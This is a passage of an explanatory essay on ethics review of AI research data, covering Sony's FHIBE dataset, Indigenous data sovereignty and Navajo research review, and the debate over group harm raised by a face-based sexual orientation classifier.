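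The answer links to WCG's page about itself, not to an approval letter, and doesn't show whether a full board met or what it asked. Hutiri and Hoag write that the collection posed no more than minimal risk because "the action of image capture" was unlikely to hurt anyone. Publishing a photograph next to the person's age, ancestry and pronouns carries more risk than taking it, and they address that under a different question, on the dataset's impact. There they warn that pronouns could expose someone to discrimination in some places, and list Sony's precautions, such as letting people decline to give their pronouns and publishing disability and pregnancy only as totals. They also judge the release about as likely to cause harm as posting pictures and personal details online, which is close to SACHRP's reasoning about everyday life.

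The protection for people outside the dataset comes from a list of forbidden uses. Nobody may use FHIBE to evaluate tools for law enforcement, emotion recognition or sorting people into biometric categories, or to infer a subject's race or religion. This partly meets Devich Cyril's objection, since police suppliers cannot lawfully use the volunteers' faces to improve their products. But an auditor who suspects a police system of misidentifying Black people cannot use FHIBE to prove it, and a wrong match by such a system can put someone in jail. Sony's choice to avoid these systems seems defensible for a company that promised its volunteers limits on use, but it leaves others to measure some of the most harmful errors.

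### Results and admitted limits

The team tested existing models on the images. The models tended to work better for younger people and people with lighter skin, though this varied by model and task, according to *FHIBE*, the team's post on a Springer Nature site. CLIP, the model that LAION used to filter its images, misjudged people's gender from their hairstyles. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, sometimes associated people of African ancestry with crime. The team attributes a link between African ancestry and rural settings to BLIP-2 in one account and to CLIP in another.

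These findings are the best argument for collecting such data. The people in FHIBE gave their pictures so that developers could find faults like these, and developers did, including some at Sony. But developers are free to ignore the results, so finding a fault doesn't ensure that anyone will fix it.

Hutiri and Hoag admit several weaknesses in the dataset. Sony had aimed for an even spread across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but older people and people with lighter skin are underrepresented. Nobody can verify the ages and other details that participants reported. Some participants may have submitted pictures taken from the web, which Sony tried to catch with an image search it knew was imperfect. Despite its precautions, Sony cannot guarantee participants' anonymity, since the dataset consists largely of their faces.

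In "The FHIBE Team", Julienne LaChance, a researcher on the team, described a subtler failure. Vendors met the targets for skin color. But in their early submissions, only white people were swimming or doing yoga, while everyone else stood in front of plain backgrounds, a difference that a count of people by ancestry would not have shown.

### Comparing the two collections

| Matter | Google's contractors, as reported | FHIBE | Where a reader could learn this |
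|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | People on the street, some of them homeless | Adults recruited online by four vetted vendors | Datasheet answer on who collected the data |
| Explanation | A "selfie game"; some heard that the phone was not recording | A written invitation that listed risks, and a signed form | Answers on notice and consent |
| Pay | $5 gift card | At least the local minimum wage | Answer on how the makers paid people |
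| Withdrawal | Google said it would delete the scans after the research | Removal on request, with a new version for all users | Answer on revoking consent |
| Later use | Google kept the scans encrypted, for this research only | Anyone who registers and accepts the terms can download them | Answers on distribution and forbidden uses |

The only clear difference between the two projects' review outcomes is that Sony's project was approved before collection began, while press reports of Google's mention no board. A reader could infer from the approval that the FHIBE board had found the selection of people equitable and the consent procedure adequate, but would not learn what the consent form permitted, what people earned or how they could withdraw.

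Google's plan gave people more protection from later use, because a scan that one company keeps encrypted and then deletes exposes them less than a public photograph. But if the volunteers in Atlanta thought they were playing a game and didn't know the phone was scanning them, they couldn't consider that protection and could hardly ask to withdraw.

Datasheet answers can be wrong when a company relies on contractors to collect its data. Google's executives believed, or at least told their colleagues, that contractors were obtaining proper consent. If the executives had filled in a datasheet in September 2019, they might have described a careful procedure that the contractors were not following. Sony's answers on pay also depend on its vendors, although it vetted the vendors first and had its own staff check the photographs.

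### What other dataset makers found difficult

Sony's experience was not unusual. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews, held between November 2023 and March 2024, with 30 people from universities and companies who had each made at least one dataset intended to be fair. Four of the paper's eight authors also worked on FHIBE, so it does not independently confirm Sony's account. Thirty interviews cannot show how common each problem is, but they give a good idea of what the problems are.

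One interviewee thought that pay had been fair across countries but could not get exact numbers from the vendor "because that was confidential". Another could not easily ask the workers for feedback because of how the vendor's platform worked. Dataset makers in this position may sincerely promise fair treatment without being able to check it.

Reaching underrepresented people is also expensive. In some regions a team would first have to hand out smartphones and hire local staff. Translation adds to the cost, and a bad translation can undermine consent. Sony avoided that difficulty by excluding people who didn't understand English. Some teams consider generating artificial faces or text instead, but an interviewee objected that these still come from "the same underlying data distribution" and have the same gaps.

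After their data was released, the interviewees could rarely tell who was using it. Academic citations were a poor guide because a paper may cite a dataset for its ideas without using it. Sony's registration system solves much of this problem by recording who downloads FHIBE and why, but Sony does not monitor what they then do with it.

The hardest problem was scale. One interviewee doubted that people would train models on fair datasets that weren't very large, and two had turned to smaller datasets for evaluation, as Sony did. Collecting FHIBE's images cost about $308,500, or roughly $30 each. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000, and neither figure includes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $30 an image, collecting as many images as LAION-5B contains would cost about $175 billion. The price per image would presumably fall with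 practice, but not enough to make a collection that large affordable. Xiang hopes that developers will learn to train good models on less data while others find cheaper ways to collect it ethically, so that the two "meet in the middle".

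## Review by Indigenous communities of research on their own data

Sony let its volunteers withdraw their pictures, but it alone decided which uses of the dataset to forbid. Some Indigenous peoples make that kind of decision themselves, through review boards that rule on a study before it starts and on its data and publications afterwards.

Indigenous communities that review research on their own data rely on Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them. Roberts and Montoya (2023) date the first publications on the idea to 2016 and apply it to cultural knowledge as well as personal information in *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty*. Brown, West and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* that, under this principle, data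 about a people are subject to that people's laws as well as those of the state where the data are stored.

### What a tribal board can decide

Native American tribes are sovereign nations and can pass their own laws on research in their territory. A clause in the Common Rule leaves these laws in force where they give people extra protection. Diné College's *IRB Procedures Manual* (2025) cites this clause when it explains that the college, which serves the Navajo, applies Navajo law alongside the federal standards. The college's review board counts risks to "traditional Navajo beliefs and practices" among the risks to participants, according to Diné College's *Institutional Review Board (IRB)* page. A board that considers such risks would have had reason to question the migration research on Havasupai blood.

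Tribal authority also lasts longer than a university board's. *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention* explains that a tribe can approve or reject any part of a study, and that tribes generally require progress reports, signed agreements on who owns the data, and permission before researchers present or publish results. These requirements cover de-identified and aggregate data too, whereas the Common Rule often doesn't require review once identifying details are removed.

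In 2018 the Arizona Board of Regents, which the Havasupai had sued, adopted a policy on consulting tribes. The University of Arizona now checks research on people against that policy. It also expects researchers to document consultation with the tribe for projects that do not count as human research, which a US review board would not normally review.

### The Navajo Nation's twelve phases

The Navajo Nation, whose territory covers parts of Arizona, New Mexico and Utah, set up its Human Research Review Board in 1996. A committee of the Navajo Nation Council appointed six of the board's eleven members, the Nation's president three, and the local branch of the Indian Health Service two. The members include physicians, an epidemiologist, a bioethicist who specializes in genetics, and a health educator whose listed expertise includes Navajo culture. The Navajo government chose nine of the eleven,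 whereas a university board may include nobody from the community being studied.

Researchers must state in their first summary how the study will benefit the participants, the Navajo Nation and themselves. They then go through the twelve phases set out in the Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board's *Procedural Guidelines for Principal Investigators*.

| Phases | What the researcher has to do |
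|---|---|
| I–II | Get resolutions of support from local bodies, such as chapters (the units of local government), school boards or health boards, and a letter of support from a tribal program |
| III–IV | Submit a complete application and present it to the board, which decides in closed session |
| V | Collect data under a one-year permit, report every quarter, and attend in person when the board considers a change of plan |
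| VI–VIII | Present preliminary findings, discuss them with the tribal program, and submit a final report with a plan for sharing the results |
| IX–XII | Transfer the data to a tribal program, submit any manuscript for a vote, report back to the communities, and send the data to the Navajo Nation Data Resource Center |

University boards rarely have an equivalent of the last seven phases. After members comment on a manuscript and the researcher revises it, it needs five approving votes, not counting the chair's. The board also approves conference abstracts and recommends that researchers present their findings locally first. A board with the power to approve manuscripts would probably have noticed Duke's outdoor filming.

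The board's power to reject manuscripts could also suppress a true but unwelcome finding, since the guidelines don't limit the grounds for rejection. The discussion with the tribal program is a milder remedy, because researchers can add its staff's interpretation to their report. The guidelines don't settle whether the board will use its vote sparingly, which matters a great deal to scientists.

### The moratorium on genetic research

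In 2001 a Navajo Nation Council committee told the Nation's research review board to prohibit genetic studies until the Nation had a policy on them. The Nation approved a moratorium in 2002, to last until the Council amends its research code, according to the Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services* (2024). Navajo people had complained that researchers misused DNA samples, did not consult them and brought them few benefits.

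*Genetic Research Involving Navajo People*, a review of 79 publications, credits the moratorium with protecting Navajo citizens but also finds that some studies continued despite it. A ban on research in Navajo territory has less control over samples already stored elsewhere.

Lifting the moratorium has taken much longer than expected. In 2017 the Navajo Times' *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research* reported broad agreement among leaders, researchers and even medicine men. The following year the Council set up a working group to write a policy. The group held conferences and trained people to explain genetics, but stopped meeting during the pandemic. It also surveyed community members, 46% of whom were unsure about lifting the moratorium and wanted more education about genetics first.

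A resolution introduced in November 2024 proposed to re-establish the group with 14 voting members, including a medicine person or spiritual adviser and three community representatives. It also included a policy statement that the Nation "retains ownership over any intellectual property, products and services" that result from genetic research with Navajo participants. An AI model trained on the participants' genomes would presumably be one of those products. The statement also covers plants, animals and ecosystems on Navajo land.

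The group that met in April 2026 had the proposed 14 seats, one of them not yet filled. Its first substantive item was a review of the policy documents written so far, according to the Navajo Nation Council's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The Council's *Approved Agenda Regular Meeting* (2026) shows that the group was still meeting on May 18. Under the 2024 resolution, its work ends only when the code has changed and the moratorium is lifted.

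### Te Hiku Media's speech recordings

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster owned by Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, shows how a community can keep control of data by collecting them itself. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori sentences aloud through a website, with groups competing against each other. Each recording was paired with its sentence, so the data were ready for training speech recognition. Te Hiku used them to build software that transcribes spoken Māori, which also makes old recordings of native speakers easier to search.

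Te Hiku refused outside companies that wanted the recordings. It releases work under the Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Under the license, Te Hiku is the data's guardian, others must ask permission, and the benefits are expected to return to Māori. Te Hiku rejects ordinary open licenses because with them, in the license's words, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world". *Language Dataset Documentation Design* (McMillan-Major, 2023), a University of Washington thesis on documenting language data with communities, quotes this passage.

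The argument is mainly about who can use freely available recordings. A large company has the engineers and computers to turn them into a product and sell it to the people who made the recordings, while most Māori speakers do not have those resources.

Te Hiku can refuse access to its data because it holds the files, whereas the Navajo board's power comes from law. Te Hiku's license binds only people who get the data from Te Hiku, so it cannot stop a company from training on Māori speech found on YouTube. Māori speakers can still use Te Hiku's tools instead of such a company's.

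### The CARE principles in a datasheet

The CARE principles are the best-known summary of what Indigenous peoples expect of those who hold their data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. An international group on Indigenous data sovereignty wrote the principles to complement FAIR, an earlier set under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR covers the technical side of sharing, while CARE concerns the people whom the data describe.

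Applied to a speech dataset in an Indigenous language, each principle would change a particular answer in the datasheet.

| Principle | Datasheet question | Typical answer | Answer that follows CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | For what purpose did the makers create the dataset? | To improve speech recognition | Adds which of the community's own goals the data serve, and what it will receive |
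| Authority to control | Did any ethical review take place, and what were the outcomes? | A university board approved the study | Adds which community body decided, what it asked for, and what conditions it set |
| Authority to control | How will the makers distribute the dataset? | Anyone can download it | Separates files that anyone may use, files for approved groups, and files for community members only |
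| Responsibility | Who maintains the dataset? | The laboratory | Adds how members can reach a local copy, have recordings removed, and learn how others use them |
| Ethics | Could the dataset lead to unfair treatment of a group? | The makers know of no such risk | Lists harms that community members identified, and the precautions agreed with them |

Much of the right-hand column comes from McMillan-Major's thesis. She analyzed ethical guidelines and licenses from Indigenous and deaf communities around the world, and used the results to expand existing documentation templates into a toolkit called C3DAR. A research team and a community fill it in together before they record anything, and update it as the work goes on. Their answers can change the dataset, whereas dataset makers usually write a datasheet too late to change much.

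Under the toolkit, for example, the community decides whether its data may be distributed for research, use in court, technical development and commercial products. It also chooses the language of the consent procedure and whether people consent individually or collectively. McMillan-Major illustrates this with an imagined archivist who plans to publish digitized documents under an open license, until the community's representatives explain that only members may see some of them.

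The toolkit is still a proposal. McMillan-Major based it on public documents, nearly all in English, and left trials with communities for later work. She also warned that documentation does little unless someone enforces it.

Brown and colleagues point out that New Zealand's universities have no internal means of tracking the Māori research data they hold, so they do not know how much they have. This problem comes before the questions above, because Māori cannot govern data that nobody can locate. Brown and colleagues propose recording where data come from, which people and places they relate to, and who has authority over them. Like the toolkit, this framework is still untested in universities.

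Papers sometimes leave out details of their ethical review at a community's request. *Impact of social determinants of health on obesity*, a study of young American Indian and Alaska Native adults, reports approvals from the Indian Health Service's national board, tribal boards or other tribal authorities, and a university board. It does not name the tribes because they asked for confidentiality. Readers can't check the approvals with the tribes, but they learn which kinds of body gave them.

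### Who speaks for the community

Community review depends on finding people entitled to decide for the community, and the local doctors in Alabama had no such right. Even a council with that right may lack the information it needs, as the Havasupai council did.

The Navajo process makes it harder for a researcher to gain approval by winning over one official, because the researcher must also convince a chapter and the board. Brown and colleagues want authority to rest with the group that fits the data, which may be a tribe, a subgroup of a tribe or a wider Māori collective. They don't say what should happen when two tribes disagree about a dataset that covers both.

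When researchers have to choose community representatives, McMillan-Major advises them to choose people who reflect the differences that the community considers important, and to explain each choice publicly. An unexplained choice can create mistrust of the project and hurt the person chosen. This advice is sound, but it still leaves researchers to select the people who are supposed to restrain them.

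### Members who disagree with their leaders

A tribe's refusal also stops members who want to take part. A Navajo family with an inherited disease may want geneticists to study it, but the tribe has had a moratorium on genetic research for more than twenty years.

Defenders of community review can answer that it normally adds to individual consent rather than replacing it, so a community's approval does not force anyone to participate. This defense is weaker for studies that reuse existing records. In the obesity study, for example, the Indian Health Service waived signed consent and privacy authorizations, so patients who disagreed with their tribe's approval probably had no chance to object.

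Tribal members can also join studies outside tribal lands. *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* notes that the bodies that regulate research on tribal lands do not necessarily regulate it elsewhere. This leaves a gap in protection, since many Native people live in cities. Beans, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) held a three-day workshop on this problem with 36 people, described in *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection*. Participants saw solidarity as a reason for tribes to review research on their people wherever it takes place, and suggested changes to tribal, university and national policy.

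The case for a collective veto is strongest for genetic data, because one person's DNA reveals something about relatives who never agreed to the study. It is much weaker for data such as one member's political opinions, where letting leaders block research could protect the leaders more than the community.

### Groups with no government

Gay people, migrants, and the 60,000 speakers of the immigrant language in the earlier speech dataset example have no council that could approve or refuse a dataset. Advocacy groups can speak about their concerns, but nobody elected them to consent for everyone.

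Deaf communities, by comparison, usually have no territory or legislature, but their associations publish guidelines, which McMillan-Major analyzed alongside the Indigenous ones. Under these guidelines, researchers should work in the community's sign language, since interpreters can distort a project, and explain the risks of video, where blurring a face to hide a signer's identity also removes part of the language. An online forum may also have moderators and rules, as ChangeMyView did. Researchers can follow such rules without believing that anyone has consented on behalf of the group.

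A paid panel of gay people or migrants could review plans for research on their group, but it would probably miss those with the most to lose, because people who hide their sexuality or have no legal status are unlikely to join. The panel's objection should therefore carry a lot of weight, but its approval should not count as the group's permission.

### Delay, cost and open data

Community review is slow. The Navajo guidelines allow two weeks for members to read an application, a month between verbal approval and the permit, and another month for each manuscript. Collecting resolutions from chapters and schools takes additional time. A doctoral student with three years of funding may give up. McMillan-Major relays advice from the Coeur d'Alene Tribe and the University of Idaho to discuss both sides' timetables at the start and plan other work for the waiting periods.

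Review also takes communities' time and money. Members of the Navajo genetics group who work for the Nation are reimbursed only for their expenses under the 2024 resolution, and many communities cannot afford a review board. Researchers could budget for the community's time in their grant applications, as they already do for equipment.

This kind of review could not handle LAION-5B's billions of links. The dataset's makers could not have identified every community in the pictures, let alone consulted each one. They could have left out material from communities that had published a refusal, but AI systems may then work badly for those communities unless they have the means to build their own, as Te Hiku did.

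The conflict with open data is easier to resolve. Roberts and Montoya object that the FAIR principles ignore that data come from people who need protection. Brown and colleagues read FAIR more generously, since it requires clear conditions of access but not access for everyone. Language archives already work this way. ELAR, an archive of endangered languages, lets depositors open a file to everyone, to registered users who accept a code of conduct, or only to people who ask individually.

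Restricted access still makes it harder for outsiders to find errors, and a community, like LAION, could turn away its critics.

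## Harm to people outside the data, and review that considers it

Gay people have no board that can refuse a dataset on their behalf, as the Navajo Nation's review board can for its members. In 2017 two Stanford University researchers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, reported that software could often distinguish gay people from straight people by their photographs. Stanford's review board had approved the research. Critics most feared harm to gay people whose photographs the researchers had not used.

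### A classifier trained on dating profiles

Wang and Kosinski took 35,326 photographs from public profiles on a US dating website. They inferred each person's sexual orientation from the gender of the partners that person was looking for, according to San Jose Inside's *Controversial Study Links Facial Features to Sexual Orientation*. They included only white people and left out bisexual people.

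Face recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers so that it can check whether two pictures show the same person. The researchers ran the photographs through existing software of this kind, trained a simple statistical model to predict sexual orientation from the numbers, and tested the model on new photographs. According to *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to their critics, updated in 2022, the model could pick out the gay person from a pair of one gay and one straight person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. The figure for men required five pictures of each man. Human judges did little better than chance.

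The 91% is easy to misread because it comes from pairs in which one person is always gay. A much smaller share of the general population is gay, so the model makes many more mistakes when somebody uses it to search a crowd. Kosinski and Wang gave an example in which the model ranks 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, from most to least likely to be gay.

| Men taken from the top of the ranking | Gay men among them | Straight men among them | Gay men expected in a random group of that size |
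|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 23 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 47 | 53 | 7 |

If police questioned the top 100, they would question more straight men than gay men and miss 23 gay men. The software would still endanger gay men, because it would find almost seven times as many of them as a random search. It would also endanger straight men whose pictures scored high.

### The researchers' defense

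San Jose Inside reported that national LGBTQ groups called Kosinski and Wang's study "dangerous and flawed". Scholars worried about governments that criminalize homosexuality. Kosinski and Wang also acknowledged the danger, noting that some countries punish same-gender sex with death.

Kosinski and his coauthor defended their study as a warning. In *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study*, Kosinski (2017) wrote that governments and companies were already using such technology, while the public and policymakers seemed unaware of what it could reveal. When critics accused him of "AI phrenology", he replied that they were shooting the messenger, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2021). He had some reason to think a warning could work, since by his account Facebook stopped making users' Likes public by default within weeks of his 2013 paper on what Likes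 reveal.

The defense is partly reasonable. The researchers used standard tools and public pictures, so keeping the result secret would not have protected anyone from a government that had already tried the same thing. Their claim that they gave no advantage to people who want to invade others' privacy is harder to accept, because Kosinski put the data and analysis code online, and a widely reported success rate of 91% could tempt an official who had never thought of trying.

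A warning also helps most when people can act on it. Kosinski and Wang admitted that few people would cover their faces, and concluded that gay people's safety depends more on tolerance and human rights than on privacy. A gay man in a country that imprisons gay men can do little with that advice.

### What the classifier had learned

The researchers found that gay men's faces tended to have narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men's, and said this fits a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. The essay *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* challenged this interpretation, arguing that some of the differences are superficial. For example, the average straight woman in the study's composite pictures appears to wear eyeshadow.

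Kosinski and Wang had listed several such differences themselves, including eye makeup, facial hair, necklines and baseball caps. They answered doubts about the dating photographs by noting that the model did about as well on Facebook profile pictures. They also list two later studies that replicated the result with independently collected data. This is good evidence that software can sort people's online photographs by sexual orientation. It doesn't show how the software does this, because people choose how to present themselves on Facebook too.

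Whether the model relies on grooming affects who is at risk. If it does, it would probably do worse on passport photographs and more often misidentify straight people as gay when they don't dress as their society expects. Either way, an official who believes in the software can hurt people with it.

### What Stanford's board could weigh

Stanford's board approved the research, according to Kosinski and Wang. It also gave permission to publish the data in anonymized form, Kosinski wrote on the page where he shares the data. In September 2017, after the protests, the American Psychological Association checked the documents behind the board's review because one of the association's journals was about to publish the paper. The paper passed the check, KQED reported.

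Readers cannot tell from these statements whether a full board met or what it discussed. The PERVADE team, a group of data ethics researchers, responded to the controversy in *"The Study Has Been Approved by the IRB"*, writing that data scientists who cite IRB review "as a certificate of ethical methods" misunderstand what boards are for.

Under the Common Rule, the board should have considered the risks to the people in the photographs. Somebody might match a published record to a dating profile, for instance, or a person might object to being used as an example of a gay face. These risks probably looked small to the board, since the people had stated publicly whom they wanted to meet.

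A gay man in another country could be harmed if his government ran similar software on passport photographs. That harm would come from applying the study's findings, so under the long-range-effects rule, a US board should not count it as a risk of the research. The board may still count the study's warning about the same harm as a benefit.

Elisa Hurley, executive director of Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research (PRIM&R), an association of research-ethics professionals, used the study as an example in *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022). She argued that people whose data train an algorithm usually face rather low risks, and that the most serious risk is to the people the algorithm is later used on.

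The same imbalance appears in consent forms. Carolyn Riley Chapman, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, told Kusterbeck that the forms must disclose a study's benefits to subjects and others, but only its risks to subjects.

### Where the rule came from

In *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm* (2022), research-ethics professionals Doerr and Meeder examined the origin of the long-range-effects rule, using reports by the national commission that wrote the Belmont Report and interviews with its members. They concluded that the government may have added the rule because researchers feared that boards would block vital studies out of concern for the public good.

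Doerr and Meeder rely mainly on an interview with Albert Jonsen, a member of the commission. He said that strengthening the report's section on justice risked a return to a situation where "the justification for research becomes a community good". They acknowledge that he was talking about justice, not the clause.

Jonsen's remark may even support the opposite conclusion. He seems to have feared that boards would use the good of the community to justify research on individuals. That is a reason to be wary of counting benefits to society, which the Common Rule allows. The evidence about why the clause exists is therefore thin, but the clause can be defended without it.

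### The case for leaving the rule alone

A board reviews a study before anyone knows the results. To weigh long-range effects, its members would have to guess how other people will use the findings. Most members are scientists or clinicians with no special skill at predicting politics, so their guesses would reflect their own opinions.

A board that can refuse a study because of how people might use the findings can also suppress findings it dislikes. In the 1950s, many respectable Americans would have thought that research showing gay men to be mentally healthy would damage society, and a board with this power could have stopped it as harmful. Unwelcome findings may also help the group they concern, since a hospital that treats Black patients worse is unlikely to change until somebody measures the difference.

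Wang and Kosinski's study would have been an obvious candidate for refusal. If their result is right, refusing it would have left gay people unaware of something that governments could easily discover for themselves. Defenders of the rule can add that laws should deal with misuse by binding the police and employers who commit it, and that boards would delay harmless studies by debating remote possibilities.

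These arguments are strong against letting boards reject research because of its long-range effects, but much weaker against letting boards ask about those effects and suggest precautions, which is most of what critics of the rule want.

### The case for weighing group harm

Doerr and Meeder would refuse research over a possible group harm only in rare cases. Sara Meeder told Kusterbeck in 2025 that boards should help researchers reduce such harm, taking into account the "wishes and fears" of the group. If her own board reviewed a project on recognizing sexual orientation, she would hope that members asked where the images came from and whether the study's scientific merit justified the risks. Asking about merit would have raised the dispute over eyeshadow before publication.

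Some group harm is also easier to foresee than defenders of the rule suggest. Doerr and Meeder, as well as Hurley, cite a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program estimated need from the cost of each patient's past treatment. Black patients had less access to care and so had cost less, which made them look healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A reviewer could have caught the problem by asking whether spending is a good measure of illness, without predicting political effects.

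Boards differ in how they read the clause. Doerr and Meeder have met professionals who consider it absolute and others who think that "should not" leaves room for exceptions. Some institutions set up boards with the freedom to consider long-range effects. A researcher's university may therefore determine whether anyone asks about group harm. Doerr and Meeder found little evidence on how common each reading is and recommended a survey of boards.

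Members who do worry about groups often feel they cannot require changes, according to Maya Sabatello, a medical scientist at Columbia University whom Kusterbeck interviewed. They tend to add text to the consent form instead, although the forms are already too long and many participants don't understand them. Adding text doesn't help people in scraped photographs, because they never sign a form. It also would not address a fear Sabatello described among deaf participants in her studies, who worried that researchers might use their data in ways that aim to eliminate the deaf community.

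Sabatello goes further than Meeder and wants boards to refuse approval or monitor a study over the long term where appropriate. That would bring back the danger of censorship. Doerr and Meeder have a related worry, that boards might become paternalistic. They want people who have suffered group harm to help decide how review should change.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford later created a separate panel to consider the effects that its review board leaves out. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *ESR*, named after the Ethics and Society Review. They report that boards such as Stanford's treat research on an algorithm, as opposed to human behavior, as not human-subjects research, so most AI projects get no board review. The new panel has influence because a large AI institute at the university won't release grant money until researchers have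 completed the process, which works as follows:

1. Researchers attach a short statement to their grant proposal. They describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, the principles they will use to reduce those risks, and how the research design applies these principles.
2. The institute judges the proposals on their merits and sends the ones it wants to fund to the panel.
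3. Faculty members from fields such as anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy read the proposals and statements and give feedback.
4. If the panel has concerns, it discusses them with the researchers, who respond or revise their plans. The panel may point out a new risk or suggest a collaborator.
5. The panel sends the institute a recommendation, and the institute releases the money. The panel can advise against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

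For example, a team building software to keep students enrolled might realize that the software could learn to focus on the students who are easiest to retain. The team could then bring in a specialist on marginalized students and test whether the software works equally well for different groups.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. All of the large proposals and 29% of the smaller seed grants went through at least one further round with the panel. Its comments were most often about harm to minority groups, involving more diverse stakeholders, harmful uses of the technology, and who was represented in the data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Some wanted more guidance on thinking through the risks.

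These answers show that researchers found the process tolerable and often useful, which matters because many expect ethics review to be a burden. Whether the process prevented any harm is still unknown. The researchers judged their own projects, most of which had barely begun, and "influenced" could mean a change as small as a new paragraph or as large as a new dataset. Researchers who hope for another grant from the same institute may also avoid criticizing its requirements, although Bernstein and colleagues had outsiders conduct the interviews. Measuring the harm prevented would require following the projects for years and comparing them with similar ones that had no such review.

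The panel would probably have had useful questions for Wang and Kosinski. More than a dozen experts in sexuality, psychology and AI read their manuscript before formal peer review, but only after the experiments. The panel could have asked them at the start to consult gay organizations, or to tell those organizations about the result before the press reported it. However, the panel would have seen the project only if Wang and Kosinski had applied to the institute for money. Training a simple model on public photographs with existing software costs little, so a review tied to grants can miss this kind of research.

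### The World Health Organization's 2026 report

On September 21, 2026, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced *Artificial intelligence-related health research*, a report on the ethics review of health research that uses or studies AI. The report cites the inference of sexual orientation from faces as an example of a risk to groups. WHO asks researchers to avoid stigmatizing the groups they study, both in their research and when they communicate the results.

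Unlike the US Common Rule, WHO's account of a fair balance between risks and benefits includes harm to families, communities and whole populations. It also relies on guidelines by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which let a committee waive consent for reusing stored data only if, among other conditions, the research poses no more than minimal risk to participants "or to the group to which the participant belongs". The Common Rule's conditions for a waiver do not require a US board to consider the group.

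WHO also gives a reason to doubt that the effects of AI research are always "long-range". A drug may take a decade to develop, but AI research can lead to a commercial product in as little as 12 months, so some harm might occur while the researchers are still presenting their results at conferences.

WHO nevertheless doesn't want to hand everything to ethics committees, which the volume of fast AI research could overwhelm. It suggests several ways to divide the work:

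- Committees could sort projects by risk, much as the European Union's AI Act does for products. They would scrutinize high-risk projects closely and perhaps send others through a faster process.
- Researchers could submit an independent assessment of their project's risk.
- Funders, journals, regulators and the committees that control access to data could oversee research that is exempt from ethics review.
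- Whoever oversees a project that reuses data could also ask how the original researchers or companies collected them.

WHO argues that committees often review research too early. In one of its examples, as with DukeMTMC, the danger became clear after approval. A university committee in New Zealand approved a researcher's use of chest X-rays from a public health service. The researcher removed identifying details and shared the images with scientists worldwide. A later project showed that individual X-rays could be linked, so anyone who held named X-rays of the same patients could have identified those patients. The hosting sites received a request to remove the images.

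The report is not binding, and WHO calls its suggestions a starting point. It covers only health research, which WHO defines broadly enough to include studies of social media posts for a health-related purpose. It would not cover a company that collects faces to improve its cameras.

### Review in three stages

Review boards could also address the problem of timing by reviewing an AI system again as it gets closer to affecting people, as Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*. Before development begins, researchers would state what the system should do, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions its output must not be used for. For example, a tool that predicts which students are struggling might alert advisors, but its predictions could not be used in official records or disciplinary cases.

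The board then adjusts its review to the stage of the project. The right-hand column below applies the stages to the sexual-orientation classifier, an example Eto and colleagues do not discuss.

| Stage | What the board checks | The sexual-orientation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system learns from existing data | Where the data came from, consent, whether the data fit the purpose, and whether researchers claim too much | Training on dating photographs |
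| 2. People test its output, but nobody acts on it | Accuracy, bias between groups, and safeguards that keep the output out of real decisions | Tests on new photographs and comparison with human judges |
| 3. Its output influences real decisions | Whether people can override it, whether they know about it, how the team monitors it, and how it will be switched off | A government or company using a similar system, without Wang and Kosinski |

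This is a clever way around the long-range-effects rule. If a hospital tests its own system on patients in the third stage, those patients are human subjects, and the board can weigh the risks to them in the ordinary way, without having to predict those risks years earlier during data collection.

But the framework depends on the same institution taking the system through all three stages. The makers of a public dataset stop after the first, and the people who download it may never submit anything to a board. Wang and Kosinski had no plan to use their classifier on anyone, so a board following the framework would have checked their data and claims but never reached the third stage. A board could still ask researchers to release a dataset only to people who agree to seek review before using it. Eto and colleagues do not propose this condition, but it would fit their framework.

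At least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework, according to Eto and colleagues. One is the University of Washington, whose staff had told LAION that its dataset needed no review.

Evidence that it works is limited so far. Eto and colleagues refined it through presentations at more than 28 institutions and conferences, where participants worked through invented cases, and they report that reviewers felt more confident afterwards. They criticize a pilot of AI questions for boards at the US Department of Veterans Affairs for measuring reviewers' attitudes rather than whether participants were better protected, but the same criticism applies to their own results. Their objection that Stanford's process might be too slow for universities with fewer resources is plausible, but they give no figures on how long either process takes.
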